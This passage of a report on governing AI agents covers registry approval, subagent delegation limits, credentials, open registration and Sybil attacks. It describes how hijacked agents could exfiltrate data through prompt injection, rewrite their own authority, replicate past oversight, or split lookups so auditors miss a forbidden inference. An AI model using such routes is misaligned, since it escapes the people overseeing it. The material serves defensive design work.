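Hiding unapproved agents is still useful. Some agents choose their helpers by searching the registry, and the search returns only those a curator has approved. The fake helper in OWASP's scenario would need the curator's approval before other agents could find it this way. AWS also points out that records may contain internal addresses that would help an attacker, so limiting who can read the records is sensible. But an agent that already has another agent's address and the right credentials can contact it without searching the registry.

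The networking software company Solo.io offers a stricter control in the enterprise version of its product agentregistry. Solo.io's *Artifact approval* explains that when a user without administrator rights publishes an agent, the product holds it in a queue where other users can't see it. The user can create a deployment for the agent straight away, but the deployment stays pending. If an administrator approves the agent, the product adds it to the catalogue and starts the deployment. If the administrator refuses, the deployment stays pending until the user deletes it or points it to an approved agent. Updates and deletions by ordinary users go through the same queue.

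This is much closer to what the administrator-only view requires, though it also has gaps. The company must switch approval on. Administrators are exempt, so one administrator can publish and deploy an agent without anyone else's approval. The product can hold back only deployments that pass through it, so a developer who can log in to the underlying cloud platform may be able to start an agent there directly, unless the company removes that access too.

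The approved agent's software might also change after approval. Solo.io's own example identifies the software by the label "latest", which developers conventionally move to each new version. Unless something fixes the exact version at approval, the platform may later run a different program from the one the administrator approved. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring an identifier that belongs to a single build.

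| | AWS Agent Registry | Solo.io's agentregistry, with approval on |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved agent appears in search | No | No |
| Unapproved agent can run | Yes | Not through the registry |
| Who can approve | Curator, administrator or authorised program | Administrator |
| Can one person publish and approve? | Yes, if their permissions allow it | Yes, if they are an administrator |
| New copy of an approved agent | Registry approval does not control it | Deploys immediately |

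### What to check before approving

A curator's review depends on the information available, and AWS concedes that curators currently see little beyond what the publisher has supplied. They may not know whether the agent has security problems, meets the organisation's compliance rules, or nearly duplicates an existing one. A careful curator will therefore want some evidence that does not come from the publisher.

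| Check | Question | Evidence beyond the request |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for this agent, and do they know it? | A reply from that person |
| Purpose | What task needs it, and does an approved agent already do that task? | A search of the registry |
| Tools | Does the task need every tool, and what could they do together? | The deployed configuration |
| Data | What can it read, and where can it send what it reads? | The owners of the data |
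| Expiry | When does its access end if nobody renews it? | Settings in the identity system |
| Creating others | Can it enrol agents, or change existing ones? | The permissions of its account |

Arroyo's test includes a small example of independent evidence. His fictional company submitted eight records, and the curator approved seven. The curator rejected the eighth, a tool for sending Slack messages, because its address was not in the company's existing list of internal tools.

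An agent's record can easily list an owner who hasn't agreed to be responsible for it. In the released version of AWS's registry, a new record requires a name, a type, a descriptor and the registry's identifier, but not an owner, according to AWS's *SDK for PHP V3*. Companies can record an owner in a tag, and AWS lets them refuse new records that lack a particular tag. But a tag shows only that someone entered a name, so the reviewer still has to ask whether the person named has accepted that responsibility.

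Names are also worth checking. The uniqueness rule in AWS's migration guide covers a record's internal name, but people read its display name. A new agent called "Finance Approvals" could cause trouble even if its internal name is unique.

Reviewers should consider an agent's tools and data together, because each permission could look reasonable on its own. An agent that reads suppliers' web pages will encounter untrusted text, but it can do little damage if it can only return a table of prices. If it also has the supplier database and an email account, instructions in a malicious page might cause it to send the database to a stranger. Reviewers also have to look at the other agents that the new one can instruct, as the confused deputy and collusion examples showed.

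The expiry date should apply to the agent's credentials and permissions. A date in a registry record may prompt someone to review the agent, but other systems will keep accepting its credentials unless those credentials have their own expiry date.

The final check, whether the agent may enrol others, matters most because a wrong answer can undo the other checks. If the agent may enrol others, the reviewer is also approving agents that nobody has described yet. An agent with no obvious "create agent" tool might still be able to enrol others if it can access a secret store containing an Entra blueprint's credentials, or run a deployment script under an administrator's account. The reviewer should look for these indirect routes as well as the permission itself.

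### Agents by the thousand

Critics of this view argue that human review can't keep up. If each review takes five minutes, a thousand new agents take about 83 hours. Some of those agents may have jobs that last ten minutes, and an agent approved tomorrow can't do a task that has to finish today. Tired reviewers may also stop reading what they approve, and then their reviews delay work without protecting the company.

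The objection is much weaker for agents that stay in service than for agents that software creates while it works. InfoQ reports that Zuora, a software company, has deployed 50 agents across its sales, finance, product and developer teams. If each agent changed once a week and needed a new five-minute review, one person could review them all in just over four hours a week. Many companies would accept that nuisance for agents with access to financial records.

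Defenders of central control can reply that people should approve templates, without having to approve each instance. Solo.io's product already works a little like this, deploying further copies of an approved agent without another review. Entra's blueprints apply the same idea to identities. An administrator approves a blueprint once, and a program then creates the identities.

Creating the blueprint requires separate authority. A person needs an Entra role such as Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator, while a program needs the AgentIdentityBlueprint.Create permission. A company that wants to keep enrolment under central control therefore has to restrict who creates blueprints, who consents to their permissions, and who can use their credentials. The credentials are probably the easiest to overlook, because they look like any other application's secrets. An attacker who steals them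 may be able to enrol new agents as well as impersonate existing ones.

A reviewer approving a template, unlike one approving a single agent, also needs to know how many instances can exist at once, how long each can last and whether they share one budget. If the purchasing company approved a blueprint for agents that could each spend 20,000 dollars a day, and a program used up Entra's quota of 250 identities, the agents could together spend 5 million dollars a day without any of them exceeding its limit.

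One sponsor can reasonably answer for 250 agents that follow the same fixed instructions. It is harder to say what the sponsor is answering for if each agent receives new instructions when it starts. Agents created from the same template may have the same tools and data, but one might compare prices while another tries to negotiate a contract. The reviewer would have to judge the template by the most harmful thing any of these agents could do with its permissions.

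How much the administrator controls then depends on what triggers the creation of each agent. If an ordinary program starts one agent for every invoice a company receives, the administrator who approves the template also knows when new agents will appear and what they will be asked to do. But if a language model can call the same program at any time, the administrator has set only an upper limit. Text that steers the model can still influence how many agents it creates and what instructions it gives them.

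## The case for letting agents create subagents within limits

Some designers would let an agent create subagents, and even enrol them, without a person approving each one, provided that no subagent ever holds more authority than its parent. Ordinary software outside the model would have to check this before the subagent starts, and would refuse a hijacked parent's request for a more powerful one.

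Much of the case is practical, because an agent may find out how many helpers it needs only after it has started. An agent comparing forty suppliers, for example, can give ten to each of four helpers. An administrator creating the helpers would have to guess the number in advance or stay available throughout. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that human attention does not grow with the amount of work, so most of the loops in the experimental agent system they built at Amazon should run without people. They do not measure how much delegation helps. Their benchmark varied the agents' tools and the review of risky calls, but did not compare agents that could delegate with agents that could not.

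Subagents can also make a system safer. Eisenach and colleagues describe a program that gives untrusted text to a new subagent with no files, network access or other authority. The program asks the subagent a fixed question and converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating anything unexpected as "unclear". The parent receives only that word. Suppose the purchasing agent used such a subagent to check whether a quotation was below 5,000 dollars. An instruction hidden in the quotation could hijack the subagent, but the subagent would have no access or authority to misuse.

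A choice among three words carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so a hundred such questions would give the suppliers at most about 160 bits of influence over the purchasing agent. This assumes that the timing of the replies reveals nothing. A dishonest supplier could still obtain a false "yes". The method also requires the child to have less authority than its parent, so it fails if the two share an account.

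If a system offers no good way to delegate, people may use a worse one. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* describes users who paste a login token into an agent's prompt so that the agent can act as them. This degrades the audit trail, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the person's.

### Four conditions on a child

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, write the limits down formally. Their paper proposes an architecture for governing agents, without a large-scale test of it. Every delegation in their design records who gave authority to whom, what the authority covers, its budget, how long it lasts and which earlier delegation it came from. For a parent delegation p and a child delegation c, they require:

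```
Perm(c)   ⊆  Perm(p)
Scope(c)  ⊆  Scope(p)
B(c)      ≤  B_remaining(p)
t_end(c)  ≤  t_end(p)
```

Perm is the set of actions the agent may take, such as reading quotations or placing orders. Scope is what those actions may apply to, such as one supplier's records. B is a budget, and B_remaining is what the parent has left at that moment. t_end is when the authority ends. The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of" and allows the two sets to be equal, so a child may have everything its parent has.

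These conditions extend attenuation to money and time. They would have stopped the purchasing agent from creating a supplier manager, because it did not hold that role itself. They also limit later generations, because if each agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, a grandchild's are also a subset of the original parent's. If a child needs more than its parent holds, Sharma and Shah require a new grant from an independent authority.

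In their sample delegation, a planning agent lets a summarising agent read and summarise one support case. The summarising agent may use up to five minutes, $1.50 and 12,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). It may not change the case or use the external network.

Software can determine that the scope "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records" only if someone has defined how the two relate. Sharma and Shah leave that definition to later, more detailed profiles. They also have no general way to translate a permission such as "read project logs" into the exact files, credentials and connections that a computer can check. If the translation is too broad, a child can meet all four conditions and still reach files that nobody meant it to have.

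### Three children and one budget

Two children can both read the same file, but they can't both spend the same 1,000 dollars. Sharma and Shah therefore add a rule for children that exist at the same time. Their budgets together must not exceed what the parent had left before it lent them anything:

```
B(c1) + B(c2) + ... + B(cn)  ≤  B_remaining(p)
```

Suppose the purchasing agent has $15,000 left of its $20,000 budget for the day, and its authority ends at 18:00. It asks for three subagents, each with permission to place orders until 16:00.

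| Child | Budget requested | Parent's remainder before | Decision | Parent's remainder after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture buyer | 6,000 | 15,000 | Accept | 9,000 |
| Stationery buyer | 4,000 | 9,000 | Accept | 5,000 |
| Computer buyer | 7,000 | 5,000 | Refuse | 5,000 |

All three requests meet the conditions on permissions, scope and expiry, and each is well below 15,000. A check that compared each request with the original remainder would accept all three and lend 17,000 in total. A check that subtracted each loan before considering the next request would reject the computer buyer's request.

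The purchasing agent can ask again for 5,000, which would leave it nothing to spend itself, or it can wait. If the furniture buyer finishes after spending 2,500, the remaining 3,500 goes back to the purchasing agent, which then has 8,500 and can lend the computer buyer its 7,000.

This is the shared budget that the purchasing agent and its ten helpers lacked earlier. The parent's own orders have to come out of it too, because otherwise the parent could lend money to its helpers and then spend the same money itself.

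Sharma and Shah also require the accounting to be atomic, which means that the check and the subtraction happen as one step that no other request can interrupt. Suppose the stationery and computer requests arrive at the same instant, when the remainder is 9,000. Two copies of the enrolment service each read 9,000, and each approves a request. One subtracts 4,000 and writes back 5,000, while the other subtracts 7,000 and writes back 2,000. The parent has now lent 17,000 out of 15,000, but the account still shows 5,000 or 2,000 left to lend, depending on which copy writes last.

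With atomic accounting, the later request has to wait and is then checked against the reduced figure. An agent that starts many helpers in parallel could trigger this bug by accident, and a hijacked one could do so on purpose.

### How L3M checks a request

L3M, short for Lean plus large language models, applies similar conditions in running code. Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so Eisenach and colleagues can prove statements about the program they actually run. L3M keeps its agents' records in a shared repository under Git, the standard version-control tool for code. The records include a ledger of every agent, its parent and the grants it has received.

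To create a child, a parent agent sends the harness a request that specifies a grant and an amount of fuel, which is L3M's budget of model calls. The harness rereads the parent's grant from the ledger, so the check doesn't depend on the parent model's account of its own authority. It then checks that the requested grant lies within the parent's in every respect, including network access, code branches and permitted mail recipients, and that the parent has enough fuel left to lend.

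The grant also specifies whether an agent may create no children, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or children that persist. The parent lends fuel to either kind of child and gets it back when the child retires.

If a request exceeds the limits, the harness refuses it rather than trimming it. Trimming would start a child without something its parent had requested for it, and the child might find this out halfway through the task. It would also let a hijacked parent request everything and reliably receive the maximum. A refusal makes the parent choose what the child needs, and leaves a record that an agent requested more than it had.

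When the child agent starts, the harness issues a token for each kind of access in its grant and offers the model only the tools those tokens cover. A child without network access has no network tool to call, so safety doesn't depend on the child obeying an instruction to stay offline. Eisenach and colleagues assume an attacker has already hijacked the model and can make it request anything. A hijacked model can still do damage within its grant, but no text it reads can widen the grant.

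Because fuel counts model calls, L3M could limit how much work the purchasing agent's children do, but the company would need another system to limit how much money they spend.

### What the proofs cover

| Property | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new child's authority | Each accepted request lies within the parent's grant | Later changes to the child's grant |
| Authority across the whole tree | Every descendant stays within the root agent's grant, plus each ancestor's own branches and mail access | Grants that a human changes later |
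| Budget | One batch of loans creates no extra fuel | Later loans, repayments and spending |
| Access tokens | An agent receives no token that its grant does not allow | Forged tokens, which the build process blocks without a proof |

Eisenach and colleagues show that a descendant can exceed the root agent's recorded grant, even if it is the root's direct child. A child also gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's recorded grant does not list.

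An agent may also have permissions that its parent lacks. If a grandparent gives its grandchild network access, the harness checks the grant against the grandparent's authority, since the grandparent issued it. The parent may have no network access. An administrator who sees that an agent has no network access therefore cannot assume that its children have none.

For the budget, let p be the parent before a batch of loans and p′ the parent afterwards. The theorem is:

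```
limit(c1) + ... + limit(cn) + available(p′)  ≤  limit(p)
```

If dollars are treated as fuel in the purchasing example, the two accepted children together have $10,000 available and the parent has $5,000. The total of $15,000 is within the $20,000 limit. To extend the proof to a whole day's work, Eisenach and colleagues would have to show that the total stays within the limit after every later loan, repayment and expense.

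All these results assume that the underlying software works, including Lean's compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and Git. They also assume that agents cannot rewrite the ledger. This second assumption fails for an agent with the grant called "wild" in L3M, which includes an unsandboxed command line. Such an agent could change its own authority with one command, and only the review of that command could stop it. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the separate checks together make the system secure. The theorems also don't prevent a person from making an unwise first grant. If a person gives an agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, its children may receive both.

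The benchmark gives some idea of how much strict limits reduce agents' success. On 37 command-line tasks, L3M agents with only reversible or bounded tools had a success rate of 27.0% when allowed three attempts. With a command line and no review, the rate was 41.7%. Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks off, reached 59.5%, though Eisenach and colleagues attribute that gap to L3M's untuned software. These figures measure the effect of limiting tools, and limiting subagents could have a quite different effect. The proofs also do not apply to OpenClaw or other popular frameworks, so somebody has to test the limits there directly.

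### Who sets the limit

In L3M, a parent needs the harness to approve every child. Other designs let the holder of a credential narrow it and pass it on without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a credential of this kind for cloud services. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature that the issuing service starts with a secret key k:

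```
s0 = HMAC(k, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "orders under 1,000 dollars")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires at 16:00")
```

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code, from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. To add a caveat, a holder applies HMAC to it with the current signature as the key, then passes on the new signature but not the old one. The recipient can add more caveats in the same way but cannot remove those already there, because that would require an earlier signature it never received. The service still has the key k, so it can recompute the chain and check the final signature.

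UCAN, a specification for signed certificates, also lets a holder pass authority on without sharing its cryptographic keys. Several people have proposed similar credentials for AI agents in drafts for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) specifies a token that lists which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Any holder can narrow these permissions offline. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes that the receiving service check every link in the delegation chain, because the last link could be valid even if an earlier one widened the authority.

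These proposals respond partly to a gap in OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application limited access to another. OAuth can record the earlier parties in a chain of delegation, but according to *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), this record is only informational, so it cannot enforce attenuation once the chain has two or more steps.

Offline credentials work well for permissions, scope and expiry, but they can't enforce a shared budget. The purchasing agent could give each of three children a token for up to 15,000 dollars of orders. None of these tokens grants more than the parent's, and a service that checks one offline has no record of the other two. Enforcing the rule on concurrent children requires a shared record of spending and a check against it before money is spent.

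Free attenuation also gives the owner of a resource no say in which agents end up using it. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) of Korea Trade Network propose letting the owner set a ceiling on delegation. Their setting is a dataspace, where organisations share data under contracts that software enforces. In their example, a customer's agent may read the public facts on a certificate of origin, such as the product code and country, and commercial figures such as the declared value. The owner's ceiling lets that agent's subagents read only the public facts, only for customs clearance, and allows only one level of subagents.

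This limit allows a subagent that checks the product's classification, but not one that looks up the consignee, because the consignee's identity belongs to a more sensitive class of data. The parent also cannot pass on its access to the declared value, although free attenuation would have allowed that. The owner only needs to decide what it will let any subagent do, and can do so without knowing how the customer organises its agents.

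Each subagent presents a chain of signatures that leads back to the customer's connector, the software that negotiates contracts for the customer. The owner's system counts the signatures to find the subagent's level, so a subagent can't pretend to be closer to the top. The credential proves identity and descent but carries no rights, so the owner's system looks up the contract before every action. If that system goes down, the agents can't act. Revoking the contract stops the whole chain, and cutting off a single subagent requires amending the contract. Lee and Lee have not tested this part of their design.

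Vault's ceiling policies are simpler and already commercially available. HashiCorp explains that when an agent acts on behalf of a user, Vault checks the user's policies and the agent's ceiling policies separately, and both must allow the request. The ceiling itself grants no permissions. By default, the agent also can't use the user's permissions to change its own limits, which matters when the user is an administrator. But the ceiling applies only to requests made on someone's behalf, so an agent acting purely under its own identity is restricted only by its ordinary policies.

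### Kubernetes and AWS

Administrators have used both attenuation and ceilings for years. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, groups permissions into roles. A user may create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, across the same area or a wider one. Someone who can read secrets in one team's part of the system can't create a role that allows reading them everywhere. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* warns new users that this rule may block some of their changes.

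Some permissions override the rule. According to *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a guide for Kubernetes users, "escalate" lets a user create roles with more rights than they have, "bind" lets them assign a role with rights they lack, and "impersonate" lets them act as someone else. An agent with any of these permissions is largely exempt from attenuation, so a reviewer checking whether an agent can create others should also check for these permissions.

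AWS offers a limit on permissions called a permissions boundary. In its example, a developer who can create roles might create one with access to every database and storage area in the company's accounts. To prevent this, a central administrator can let the developer create only roles that carry the administrator's boundary. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an account or role with a boundary can do only what both its own policy and the boundary allow. The boundary isn't tied to the developer's own permissions, so the new role may have rights that the developer lacks.

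A scheduler that only starts other agents doesn't need to read invoices. Under attenuation, the company would have to give it access to invoices just so it could pass that access to its children. Under a boundary, the children can have access that the scheduler lacks. But a hijacked scheduler could then instruct its children to use that access, which is the confused deputy problem again. A company that worries more about this than about an overpowered scheduler can require each child to stay within both its parent's authority and the boundary.

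### What a child learns, and how many there are

Lee and Lee point out that the ceiling on a subagent's rights does not stop its parent from looking up data the subagent can't request and pasting it into the subagent's prompt. The subagent may be more exposed to attack than its parent. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a web reader with no access to the supplier database, but includes some supplier records in its instructions. A malicious page could then instruct the reader to send those records elsewhere.

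One remedy is to restrict the messages between agents as well as their rights. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent that can use the network but not read the code. The private agent sends the researcher a question and gets back a summary. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z what is already public. If M always has a fixed length of k bytes, the information that can leak is at most:

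```
I(S; E | Z)  ≤  H(M | Z)  ≤  8k bits
```

A single 200-byte question could therefore leak at most 1,600 bits, no matter how many pages the researcher visits, which is enough for a password but not for much source code. This bound holds only if the agents share no other channel, including the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

The four conditions also don't limit the number of children. A family of agents sharing one spending budget could still flood suppliers with requests for quotations or produce more logs than anyone can read. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include agent populations that replicate and oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

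A platform can limit how many children each agent may create and how many levels deep delegation may go. One sample configuration in Sharma and Shah sets a maximum fan-out of three. If every agent may have three children and delegation may go three levels deep, one agent can have 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants. At five levels, it can have 363. Either limit alone leaves the total unbounded, because an agent could still have unlimited children at one level or unlimited levels of descendants.

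If the platform counts only the children that are still running, an agent can also keep replacing those that finish. A daily quota on the total number of agents a family creates would prevent this, provided that the platform does the counting. Fuel has a similar effect in L3M, where a family with a budget of 500 model calls can contain at most 500 agents that call a model, assuming that the accounts stay correct for the whole run.

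A purchasing agent that may approve other agents' orders can pass that right to a child, and a single child is enough to get around the two-approver rule. Neither a quota nor the four conditions can prevent this. The company would need an independent limit on permissions that bars accounts created by an agent from approving orders, even if the parent may approve them.

An expiry time reduces how long a child agent can outlast a disabled parent, but it does not end the child's authority immediately. When L3M retires an agent, it also retires the agent's descendants, but Sharma and Shah accept that a disconnected agent may not learn of a revocation immediately. For high-risk work, they recommend short-lived grants and an online check that the grant is still valid.

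None of these limits stops an agent from assembling a forbidden result from permitted steps. Lee and Lee leave this problem unsolved and think it probably matters most, because planning agents are meant to break goals into permitted steps. For example, one child agent might look up who joined a department this month, while another looks up the department's total payroll before and after. If only one person joined, the parent agent can subtract to find that person's salary, which no agent had permission to see. The parent could have done this alone, since it must have held both permissions to pass them on. But when it splits the lookups between two children, neither child's log contains the whole calculation, so an auditor is less likely to notice.

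## The case for open registration

Reserving enrolment to administrators and letting agents create subagents within limits both work when somebody has authority over all the agents involved, as is usually the case inside one company. But suppose the purchasing agent finds a supplier on the web that the company has never dealt with, and the supplier's agent answers its enquiry. No administrator is in charge of both agents. People who favour open registration argue that agents in this position have to introduce themselves, much as a new website does, and that safety should depend on what others later let each identity do.

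The supplier needs to know whether the purchasing agent can commit its company to pay, and it can check that when an order arrives. Knowing who approved the agent's creation is unnecessary, and the supplier has no reason to trust that person's standards. A single gatekeeper for all agents would have to judge them for purposes it could not foresee, and might keep out its competitors' agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can give identities to its own agents but has no incentive to give them to anyone else's. Agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer.

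Refusing to register agents may not keep them out. An agent can use the website meant for human customers without declaring that it is an agent, and Reid and colleagues note that nobody can enforce disclosure. A service that lets agents register at least gets an identifier it can attach limits and complaints to.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

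| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Whom the purchasing agent meets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | A stationery buyer run by the same company |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a mediator | The shared framework | A supplier's agent in a marketplace that both companies have joined |
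| Open environment | Nobody | Verification, or none | A sales agent it found on the web |

The argument for open registration is weak under singular governance, because an administrator can decide. In a marketplace, the operator can admit members and refuse others. Open environments are the only ones where nobody has the standing to issue identities to everyone.

An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are, and the tier can change by accident. For example, a company may build a customer-service agent to talk to people and treat it as an internal system. Once a customer sends their own agent, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern.

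Some agents already register themselves. Sage's AI Village, an experiment that has run for over a year, gives agents a shared environment and asks them to interact with agents outside it. According to Reid and colleagues, the village's agents have added themselves to public directories such as a2aregistry.org and published files that tell other agents how to contact them. Reid and colleagues still recommend that organisations treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

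### How a program registers itself with OAuth

In OAuth, the program that wants access is the client, and the service that issues its access tokens is the authorisation server. Developers traditionally registered each client by hand with each server. This is impractical when a developer cannot know which organisations will run the software. Richer, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, specify an automatic method with four steps:

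1. The client or its developer may obtain an initial access token, which is permission to register.
2. The client or its developer may obtain a software statement, a signed description of the software.
3. The client sends a description of itself to the server's registration address, with the token or statement if it has one.
4. The server returns a client identifier, the details it has recorded and, for some clients, a secret.

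A request from the purchasing agent might contain this:

```
{
  "client_name":   "Purchasing Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://buyer.example/callback"],
  "grant_types":   ["authorization_code"]
}
```

Once the user has approved access, the server sends the user's browser to the redirect address with a one-time code. The server records this address beforehand so that an impostor cannot have the code sent elsewhere.

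Registration is open if the server accepts requests without an initial access token, and protected if it requires one. Richer and colleagues recommend that servers accept open requests because this lets more software work together, though servers may limit the rate of requests. Developers commonly get the token by registering manually on a web page. Requiring a software statement is a separate choice.

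| | No software statement | Software statement required |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can register under any description | Anyone can ask, but a recognised issuer must have described the software |
| Protected | Only token holders can register, under any description | Only token holders can register, and a recognised issuer must have described the software |

Developers typically ship the same software statement with every copy of a program, so anyone with a copy can present it. Richer and colleagues warn that in most cases the statement is not enough to identify the software fully.

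Without a statement, the server must rely on the information a client provides about itself, so a hostile client can use the name and logo of a well-known one. Richer and colleagues suggest comparing the logo's web domain with that of the redirect address, and warning users about clients that registered recently or that nobody has trusted before. They also suggest that servers let old registrations expire, because a program that runs in a browser may register again each time the page loads, leaving unused identifiers behind.

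#### A client identifier opens nothing by itself

After registering, the purchasing agent has an identifier and perhaps a secret, but no access token. To get one, it usually sends a user to the authorisation server, where the user logs in and sees which program is requesting access. If the user agrees, the server sends a code to the redirect address, and the agent exchanges the code for a token. Clients that no user has approved cannot read anything, however many are registered.

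OAuth also has a flow called "client credentials", in which a client gets access on its own behalf, without a user. If a server let self-registered clients use this flow and gave them useful permissions by default, registering would be enough to get access. Richer and colleagues allow servers to refuse that combination, so whether registration is harmless depends partly on how an administrator configures the server.

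The usual flow also relies on the user's judgement. If the approval page shows a name the client supplied, the user may approve the wrong program.

### The Model Context Protocol's change of method

The Model Context Protocol needs some form of registration because people want to connect agent programs to tool servers whose operators don't know the program. Dynamic Client Registration suited this well because a program could get an identifier without involving the user. But each program had to register with each server it connected to, and servers had to store records written by strangers.

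The protocol's maintainers have since moved to a different method. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended documents that clients publish about themselves and left Dynamic Client Registration optional, and the revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers could remove it in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

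Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference for clients that support every registration method. A client should first use an identifier it already holds from registering with that server in advance. If it has none, it should try a published document, then Dynamic Client Registration, and finally ask the user to type in the details.

A client using the published document puts a short file at a secure web address, which becomes the client's identifier. When the purchasing agent asks for access, it sends that address to the authorisation server. The server logs the user in, fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the address exactly and that the file lists the redirect address in the request. The server may set its own policy on which web domains to accept. It then shows the user the client's name and issues a code only if the user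 approves.

This is still open registration, because anyone with a web domain can publish a file. It makes impersonation harder, because an impostor cannot publish a file at somebody else's domain. The file can still contain a false name, so users and servers should check the domain too. The identifier also works with every authorisation server, and none has to store a permanent record of it.

A file at a public address proves who wrote the description, but not which program is presenting it. The specification's example describes a desktop program that has no secret and receives its codes on the user's machine. Another program on that machine could send the same address as its identifier. Clients can prevent this by signing their requests with a private key, which the specification permits but does not require.

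Neither method guarantees each agent its own identity. A company running fifty copies of the purchasing agent could use one file for all of them. But OAuth's dynamic method allows each copy to register separately and receive its own secret.

### Directories that anyone can join

An agent also has to find the agents it wants to deal with. In 2025, Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed the Agent Name Service, a directory modelled on the internet's system for looking up website names. A registration authority checks an agent's application, a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the agent's name to its cryptographic key, and the directory adds an entry. Anyone who looks up the name can check the signature on the answer. To remove an agent, the authorities revoke its certificate and delete its entry.

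The registration authority's requirements determine how open such a directory is. If applicants only have to prove that they control a web domain, almost anyone can join. The certificate then shows that an agent holds the right key for its name, but not that its supplier is honest.

The NANDA Index, which Raskar, Chari and colleagues described in 2025, stores very little centrally. Each entry points to a signed document elsewhere that lists the agent's abilities and addresses. Outside organisations can sign particular claims in that document, such as that the agent passed an audit. An agent's operator can update the document without changing the index. The designers aim to make revocations take effect in under a second.

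Project NANDA, the MIT effort behind the index, also plans to collect reputation scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues note that agents would supply these scores by reporting on one another, so a group of them could inflate its own scores or damage a rival's, and no operator would be responsible for the result. Reid and colleagues are also sceptical about revocation in decentralised systems generally, because without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Designers therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

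### SAGA and MAGIQ

A directory can be open to anyone who proves they are human without being open to every agent. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central service, the Provider, with which users register themselves and then their agents. An outside identity service first certifies that the user is human. The user then creates the agent's keys and signs its details, including the device it runs on. The Provider adds its own signature, and no administrator judges what the agent is for.

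The user also writes a contact policy that states which agents may approach theirs. To make contact, another agent requests a one-time key from the Provider. If the policy allows it, the two agents use that key to set up a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues a token that lets them communicate directly for a set time or number of requests. Users can deactivate only their own agents.

Syros and colleagues call it crucial that agents cannot register other agents without human oversight. SAGA is therefore stricter than open registration, and stricter than designs that let agents register the agents they create. Dishonest people can still register hostile agents under their own names. SAGA caused little slowdown in tests on tasks such as scheduling meetings and filing expenses, but the design assumes the human check, and the tests do not measure how well that check would work.

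*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAGA with cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. A certificate authority certifies each user's key, and each user certifies their agents' keys. Users also limit how many sessions an agent may hold, how many messages it may send and how long it may stay active.

The message budget uses a hash chain. H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For a budget of three messages, the agent picks a secret s0 and computes:

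```
s1 = H(s0)
s2 = H(s1)
s3 = H(s2)
```

The owner signs s3. The agent reveals s2 with its first message, and the recipient checks that H(s2) equals s3. The agent reveals s1 with its second message and s0 with its third, after which it has nothing left to reveal. The recipient can enforce the owner's limit without knowing anything else about the agent. Each message can also be traced to the agent and its owner, which helps if someone later disputes who asked for what.

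Avizheh and colleagues assume that the certificate authority can tell humans from bots and that users are trustworthy. They consider an attacker who clones a hijacked agent, and note that Sybil attacks would be possible if the clones could pass as separate identities. Their model does not cover an owner who deliberately sets up many agents.

### Many names at once

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines whether computers in an open network can tell that several identities belong to different parties when messages are all they receive from each. One test is to give every identity a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth. Suppose the weakest machine the network is meant to admit can complete one task a minute. An attacker with a hundred times its power can complete a hundred tasks in that minute and so pass as a hundred parties. If the network tests identities at different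 times, the attacker can reuse its machines and pass as any number of parties.

The other way is to accept a newcomer when enough existing members vouch for it. If three members are enough, an attacker who controls three accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the parties' resources are and how closely they coordinate.

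With open registration, forty good reviews of a supplier may all come from the supplier, but registration alone does not let forty unknown agents read the files of the purchasing agent's company. An attacker collects whatever each newcomer receives automatically, multiplied by the number of identities it registers. If newcomers receive nothing of value automatically, even a million identities collect nothing, which is the best argument for separating registration from access.

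Few services can give newcomers nothing. They usually offer some free use, a place in search results, a vote, or at least the chance to message someone. Reid and colleagues describe Sybil attacks on any process that treats the number of agents as a signal, including reputation scores and group decisions.

### One name after another

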